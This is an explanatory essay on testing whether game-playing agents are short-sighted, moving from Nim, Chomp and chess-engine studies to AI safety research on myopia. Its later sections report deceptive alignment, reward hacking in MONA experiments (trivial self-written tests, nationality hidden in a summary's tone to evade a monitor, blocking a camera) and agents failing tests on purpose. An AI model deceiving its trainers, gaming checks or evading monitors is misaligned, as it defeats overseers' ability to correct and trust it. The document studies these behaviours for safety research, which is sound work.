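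Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to the odd-or-even counting. With one corner of a chess position covered, you can usually still tell roughly who is ahead. In Nim, a single hidden match can change who is winning, so learning most of the pattern is almost useless to a network. Self-play makes this worse because weak players often win from lost positions, which produces wrong labels.

Two control experiments on five piles support this explanation. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables and kept the rest of the training the same. The table's top-ranked move was correct about twice as often as the network's. In the other, they kept the networks but changed the game so that each player could take matches only from their own piles. Perfect play then means taking one match at a time, with no need to count odd and even, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.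 The reward was the same throughout, so it can't explain why some players succeeded and others failed. The controls don't show what went wrong with seven piles, where a table would need to visit far more positions.

A network can hold the rule. Garrido Merchán's method of setting weights by hand produced a network that never lost from any of 448 winning positions in three-pile Nim. The hard part is learning the rule from games, and the difficulty may depend on what the network gets as input. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and coarse weights can't play perfectly on boards of every size if they see only the current position. The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks such as those in the Nim experiments.

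Showing the network the previous position too avoids this problem. Suppose a player leaves 1, 4 and 5, where every column is even, and the opponent turns the 5 into a 2. That changes all three columns, and the player can change them back by turning the 4 into a 3. The player only has to compare the old and new sizes of one pile, however many other piles there are. In a test with 20 piles and a million labelled examples, a network that saw both positions learned to reply correctly, while one that saw only the current position did poorly. A network that relies on the previous position would therefore fail on a board set up without one, whatever its objective.

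### Good results and missed wins

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the usual starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. In a Nim game that starts with one pile of 2 and a hundred piles of 1, the first player wins by taking both matches from the pile of 2, since every later move then removes one of the hundred remaining piles. A program can become a champion by learning this one move. On a board with one pile of 2 and 57 piles of 1, the winning move is to take only one match from the pile of 2, so the program loses if it takes both as before. A program needs expert knowledge to pass the test boards, but training for results in ordinary games may only produce a champion.

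In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) measured this gap in Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it and everything below and to the right of it, and whoever has to take the top left square loses. Kong and colleagues trained one set of players with the usual AlphaZero method. For a second set, they added a training signal that pushed the policy network towards the moves a perfect solver would make, and kept self-play, search and the reward for the result the same. The table shows how often the players' moves agreed with the solver, first in their own games and then in positions reached by random moves.

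| Game | Own games: usual training | Own games: with solver's moves | Random positions: usual training | Random positions: with solver's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 59% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40% | 83% |

The players with the usual training didn't play a perfect game in 60 on any of these boards. In Chomp, their first move was always a mistake. In Connect Four, their first mistake came about two plies in, on average. The solver's scores for Connect Four favour quick wins, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win. But in the example game that Kong and colleagues show, the position swung repeatedly between won, drawn and lost, so many of the mistakes were real. The samples of random positions were small, at 34 to 56 per board.

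The same training worked on square Chomp boards, where the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Nobody has found such a simple strategy for the 9-by-10 and 10-by-11 boards.

Kong and colleagues suspect that the signal from search and results is too weak, and they found one way it misleads. In Connect Four, players with the usual training won from 14 per cent of the positions that the solver scored as lost, because the opponent missed the win. Each of these games taught the value network that a lost position was good. These games can't be the only problem, since players trained with the solver's moves played better even though their figure was higher, at 17 per cent.

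The extra signal from the solver's labels shows that a failing player can learn the missing moves. However, it also makes a later pass harder to interpret, because the labels correct one move at a time, much like the rewards given to M, the γ = 0 player.

### Winning moves that the output drops

A network can also find the winning move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the Leela Chess Zero network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead. For each of the network's 15 layers, they set to 0 whatever the later layers add, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles.

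Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it forgot. A puzzle counted as forgotten only if the network, after the right first move, gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent. About 46 per cent of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two, which take three plies, like the fork in tic-tac-toe.

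In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network played a quiet move instead. The filters favour difficult puzzles, but sacrifices are also more common among forgotten puzzles in an ordinary set of 10,000, where they appear in 57 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 26 per cent of the solved ones.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions and found that look-ahead had not broken down. Activations at the square where the third ply lands still had a large effect on the winning move's probability. Zeroing the one attention weight that carries this information back to the first move still lowered the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Leela's network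 has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose.

The late layers seem to favour safe play. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would affect features such as each king's safety. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later ones favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When they altered the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

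On the ordinary set, the same change solved 519 more puzzles and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore moves that an earlier layer had found. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, so a more aggressive network would do better for that reason too. The change still shows that a preference for safety was keeping many winning moves out of the output.

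The training objective didn't reward this caution. Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average it spent 93.1 per cent of its visits on the winning move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the right answer. They probably never came up in training, and the network applied a habit that suits ordinary games.

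With enough search, the full engine solves the forgotten puzzles, so a tester who can add search should do so before concluding anything from a failure. But search can also miss wins. Zhou and Riis describe a game in which Leela examined over a million positions without finding a forced mate in five moves, because its policy network rated a different check higher. Engines without that kind of guidance also search some lines less deeply than others. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on a famous composed puzzle with a forced mate 30 plies deep. Stockfish rated the losing side as better until its nominal depth reached 37, because it had cut short its analysis of the winning line.

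### When a quick win has no advantage

Some failures aren't mistakes at all. X is to move here:

```
X  O  O
4  X  6
7  8  9
```

X can complete a line at 9. But 4, 6 and 7 also keep a forced win, because each adds a second threat to the one at 9, and O can't block both or complete a line of its own. Only 8 gives up the win. The returns, counting one step from each of X's turns to the next, are:

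| X's move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 6 or 7 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A myopic player always takes the win. A player with γ = 1 has four equally good moves, and if it breaks ties at random, it completes the line only one time in four. On this board, failing suggests a far-sighted objective. The problem persists just below γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, winning at once is worth only 0.01 more than winning on the next turn, and a network's estimates can easily be wrong by more than that.

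In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) documented delayed wins in an AlphaZero-style program that played Hex on a nine-by-nine board and was trained without a discount factor. In one position, Black could win immediately by connecting its two sides. In most of 100 search runs, the program preferred a move that would win one turn later. In another endgame, nearly every move had an estimated value above 0.98, and 49 of 100 continuations took more moves than necessary.

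They therefore changed each test board so that the opponent would win if the program didn't make the expected moves. On boards without this threat, the program passed less often, sometimes only because it took a longer route to the same win. The fork board doesn't need this change, since every move except the fork already gives up the win. A tester should check whether the same is true of the boards with an immediate win.

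AlphaZero "is only optimised for achieving an end result", according to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), and Leela inherited this objective. A forum post from May 2020, *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, describes how version 0.24.1 gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames. It finished the game only when it was about to run into the 50-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. That month, Leela's developers announced in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) that they had added support for an output that predicts how many moves are left in the game, so that the search could choose the shorter way to win. Leela's settings for the final of a 2021 engine championship still included it.

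Another remedy is to lower γ slightly. Many games played by the program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) approached its limit of 250 plies. Its search now multiplies values by 0.99 per ply, so a win 50 plies away is worth about 0.61, and its training applies a milder factor of 0.998. Games became easier to finish, but several other things changed at the same time, so nobody knows how much the discounting helped.

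Drawn positions show the same indifference. In a chess example from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero simplified to a certain draw where a grandmaster would have kept playing in the hope of a mistake. Both choices hold the draw against perfect play, so a tester who accepted only the grandmaster's move would fail a player for assuming a perfect opponent.

A player might also fail on purpose. *New engine releases & news H1 2026* lists a chess engine with a switch that makes it search for the worst move. A player that can recognise a test could do something similar during tests and play normally otherwise.

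### Comparing the player with a γ = 0 control

The most useful way to interpret failures is to train a second player with γ = 0 and keep everything else the same, including the network, the reward and the amount of training. For a table like the ones in the tic-tac-toe experiment, that means changing one number. In an AlphaZero-style program, the search must ignore any simulated result after the next move, and the value network must learn to predict only the next reward. It is better to train both players on the same recorded games, because in self-play they would meet different opponents and positions.

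The myopic control should find immediate wins and stay at chance level on forced-win boards. If it also misses the immediate wins, something is wrong with the training, and its results on the other boards are not evidence about γ. The tester also needs a player with a known γ above 0, trained in the same way, to show whether far-sighted players learn to pass. Suppose the control passes a type of board 20 per cent of the time and the far-sighted player 90 per cent. A failure is then eight times as likely from a player like the control as from one like the far-sighted player (80 per cent against 10 per cent).

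If the far-sighted player passes only 30 per cent of the time, the control is only 1.14 times as likely to fail one test, and about four times as likely to fail ten in a row. On seven-pile Nim, far-sighted training left the network close to chance level, so no number of failures there would show anything about γ.

These calculations treat each board as independent evidence, which overstates the evidence when the boards resemble each other. A network like Leela's could fail a hundred boards for the same reason, that they all require a sacrifice. A tester should therefore mix boards with different kinds of winning move and include positions from the player's own games.

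Longer training helps to separate a slow learner from a myopic one. On five-pile Nim, the value network's accuracy kept rising, reaching 90 per cent after 500 rounds. A γ = 0 player has nothing to learn on a forced-win board, so more games should leave it at chance level. A flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that γ = 0, as seven-pile Nim shows, but the tester can then change the network or the game, as Zhou and Riis did, while keeping the reward and γ the same. If the player starts to pass the test, γ wasn't the obstacle.

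Repeated failure is good evidence of a myopic objective when the player takes immediate wins, stays at chance level on varied forced-win boards however long it trains, and does no better than the control on boards where far-sighted players with the same training succeed. This conclusion is about how the player chooses moves, which may not match the γ in its settings. For example, if a programmer sets γ to 0.95 but a bug marks every move as the last of its game, the learning rule never passes a later result back to an earlier move. The trained player then maximises only the next reward, just like the control.

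## Short-sightedness as a safety property

In a game-playing program, accidentally setting the discount factor γ to 0 would be a bug. Some AI safety researchers want to produce the same effect on purpose in more capable systems, because an agent that gives later outcomes no weight has no reason to deceive people now to gain something later.

The deception they have in mind comes from a 2019 series of posts on systems that learn aims of their own during training. One of the posts, *Deceptive alignment* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, describes a system whose aim differs from the one its developers intended and which learns that training will modify it if it scores badly. It can therefore protect its aim by scoring well during training, then pursue that aim afterwards.

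Deceiving now for a later gain only makes sense for an agent that cares about future reward. Suppose deceiving loses the agent 1 point now and gains it 1,000 points 1,000 steps later. This is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.993, so an agent with γ = 0.99 wouldn't do it. If the gain were a million points, the threshold would fall to about 0.986 and the same agent would deceive. An agent with γ = 0 wouldn't deceive for any later gain, however large.

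### Doubts about the proposal

The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) calls an agent of this kind "time-limited myopic" and defines the term as having a "time discount rate of zero", which here means a discount factor of 0. Like the LCDT post, it warns that myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic system.

Its main example is a button. Pressing it gives an agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 points in the next one. (An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a game from the first move to the last.) If an episode counts as one step, leaving the button alone pays when γ is above 0.1. The post uses this choice as a stand-in for deception, since both give up reward now for more later, and looks for agents that reliably press the button. Several kinds of agent might not, even with γ = 0:

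- An agent may expect the agents in other episodes to reason as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which leaves it with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, which leaves it with 0.
- An agent may not know where in the sequence it is. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being one of those expects to lose by pressing.
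- An agent may suspect that an earlier agent is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. It might then give up a point to benefit the earlier agent.
- An agent may simply have the aim of not pressing the button.

The last case is an example of a general problem. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic objective, as Armstrong and Mindermann's copying reward showed, so knowing that an agent is myopic can't by itself prove that it is safe. According to the post, this is unlikely to matter in practice, because there is no apparent path by which training would gradually reach such an objective.

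For the other cases, the post suggests giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, which ignores any link between their choices and those of similar agents. A commenter adds that common training methods already favour this theory, since they reward each action separately. Selecting among whole policies may undo that effect, as it did for the γ = 0 learners that cooperated with their future selves.

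*A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, 2021) argues that short-sighted agents need not be useless for long tasks. An agent whose only aim is to give the answer that a certain trusted person would give may have to reason about events years away, because the person would. But its aim concerns only its next output, so it gains nothing from deceiving anyone.

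Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, objected in the comments that the foresight is in the work itself, so a design for a machine that has to function for days is far-sighted whatever kind of parts produced it. Another commenter, dxu, added that an agent that copies somebody accurately enough to plan as well as they do will also copy any deception they would engage in. Hubinger agreed and replied that the agent should copy somebody who wouldn't deceive. Yudkowsky still worried that accurate copies would arrive years too late and that inaccurate ones would be deadly if people used them for vast amounts of work.

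The commenter TekhneMakre argued that an agent that thinks about distant consequences will tend to acquire values about them. Hubinger accepted that this would happen by default, but did not accept that it has to. They disagree about what such an agent wants, and its moves on a test board are only indirect evidence of that.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps that only work together, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have stopped.

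Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the return. MONA leaves out every reward after the present one and adds an overseer's approval, so in situation s the agent chooses the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a program or another model, but it must not base its approval on what the action led to. So an action that sets up a later trick earns no extra reward when the trick succeeds.

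Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence all of them. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step.

The approval limits how well the agent can play. If the approval equals the value of what follows under optimal play, MONA produces an optimal policy, just as the myopic player M played perfectly when its rewards were F's values. If the approval equals the value under some expert's play, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do much better, as did the match player that chose its moves by the results of random games.

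### Three experiments against ordinary training

In two of the experiments, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and the task had two steps. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could affect what the agent learned to do in the first.

In the coding task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, and the code earned points for passing the agent's own tests. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests. In an interview on Filan's AI safety podcast, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, gave the example of an agent whose only test is that an empty list gives 0 and whose code always returns 0. Agents trained this way earned a high reward, but their code did badly on better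 tests the researchers had held back. MONA agents earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

Filan asked why MONA agents wouldn't write trivial tests too, since those are correct. Lindner thought that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and said that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. The result therefore seems to come partly from the overseer's judgement as well as from the short horizon.

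In the loan task, the agent rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the new text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It avoided the monitor's penalty by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the application and kept the correct answer the same, this agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

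The third task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push both into the hole. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box, as the designers intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without blocking the camera.

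A longer horizon doesn't always give a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They also point out that a myopic agent could take the first step of a reward hack by chance and then exploit it. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but does not guarantee that it never happens.

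### Where the approval comes from

How the overseer arrives at its approval matters. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality, because the approval now depended on the outcome. At the extreme, if an overseer plays out the whole task and returns the final reward as its approval, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

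Filan raised an objection from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the overseer decides whether to approve each paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. If the imagined book contains propaganda that wins the overseer over, the approval rewards a long-term plan to manipulate. Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the preparatory steps would usually look odd and earn less approval.

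Filan suggested that an overseer with intermediate foresight is the dangerous kind. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve the preparations for it, and neither will one who foresees both the reward and the bad means the agent would use to get it. An overseer who foresees the reward but not the means might approve the preparations. Lindner thought this combination was less common than the other two, but accepted that a prediction market used as an overseer might have it.

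Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested learned approval on the grid with the camera. In Farquhar and colleagues' released neural-network results, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA with perfect approval led to reward hacking in 0.0 per cent and the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. Heath confirmed these figures from the released files without repeating the full training, and reran only the table-based version.

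Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking. The approval was the difference between these estimates. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

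### What a board tells MONA's developer

On the fork board, where cell 4 is X's only winning move, the reward for every move is 0 until the game ends. A fully trained player would do the following:

| X's training | What favours cell 4 | X's move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, γ = 0.9 | a win on X's next turn, worth 0.9 now | 4 |
| γ = 0, reward for the result only | nothing | a guess |
| MONA, with an overseer who recognises forks | approval of 0.9 now | 4 |
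| MONA, with an overseer who doesn't | nothing | a guess |

The players in the first and third rows make the same move, so a pass can't show whether the foresight came from the overseer's approval or from multi-step optimisation. After MONA training, a pass is a good sign about the overseer but isn't evidence that the training was myopic. A failure might mean that the overseer missed the fork or that the player, like Heath's agent, needed more training.

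A board where the overseer is wrong is more useful. Suppose the overseer overrates the centre, giving cell 5 an approval of 0.5 and cell 4 only 0.2. A player that follows the approval takes 5 and gives up the win, while one that learned from results takes 4. If a player supposedly trained with MONA keeps taking 4, later rewards may have reached it through a bug or through approval that depends on outcomes. The tester should use boards from training, because on a new board the player might have generalised from cases where the overseer was right. The camera task works the same way, since approval and total reward favour different actions there.

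The approach could also show how far a MONA player can surpass its overseer. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have struggled to produce it, because human overseers wouldn't have seen its value. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's value estimates and measuring how much better than the amateur it became. Lindner liked the idea, but nobody had run the experiment.

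### Beyond the end of the game

A forced-win board tests foresight within one game. An AlphaZero-style player with γ = 1 gives full weight to a win 40 moves away, but its return stops when the game ends, so training doesn't reward it for effects on the next game. Much of the safety worry is about aims that extend past the episode, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence after release. A player can be fully far-sighted within a game and have no such aims.

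A tester could check how much X values the next game by linking two games. Suppose X can win the present game but would then start the next one in a lost position, whereas a draw now would let it start the next one in a won position. Let g be the weight X gives to the next game, and 1 − g the weight it gives to the present one. If a win scores 1 and a draw or loss scores 0, winning now is worth 1 − g and drawing is worth g, so X should accept the draw only if g is above 1/2. The test is informative only if X knows the games are linked.

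Real systems may be harder to test. In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects systems that maximise the return on a single action to typically behave like systems that seek reward over a whole episode, so ordinary tasks would not tell them apart. A later Redwood Research post argues that a reward-seeking system may respond to distant incentives even though only local ones shaped it. For example, an adversary might promise to reward it afterwards for helping to disempower its developers.

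A system's aims can also change after a test. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that an ambitious aim might arise by chance during use, or because somebody gives the system an especially ambitious task. If the system has a persistent memory, the aim might need to arise only once.

Researchers at OpenAI draw a related distinction on the company's alignment blog between models that seek a grader's approval as an end in itself and models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. A game player of the second type would try to win every game so that its developers wouldn't change it. On any forced-win board, it would make the same moves as a player that aimed only to win.

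### Why a pass counts for more than a failure

To claim that a player is myopic is to claim something about all its choices, so one clear exception counts against it, while a failed board is only one case that fits. Suppose a developer trains a player with γ = 0 and a reward for the final result only, and wants to know whether it turned out myopic. The developer starts with these probabilities:

- 90 per cent that the player is myopic and guesses on forced-win boards;
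- 5 per cent that it is far-sighted and passes each board 90 per cent of the time;
- 5 per cent that it is far-sighted but does no better than guessing on these boards, because it has a blind spot, uses its foresight only elsewhere, or fails on purpose.

The developer then tries three boards with five legal moves each. If the player passes all three, the probability that it is myopic falls from 90 to about 16 per cent. If it fails all three, the probability rises to only about 95 per cent. More failures can't raise it further, because a far-sighted player of the last kind fails just as often as a myopic one. To go beyond 95 per cent, the developer needs evidence that distinguishes the two, such as the results of linked games or signs of longer-term aims inside the network.
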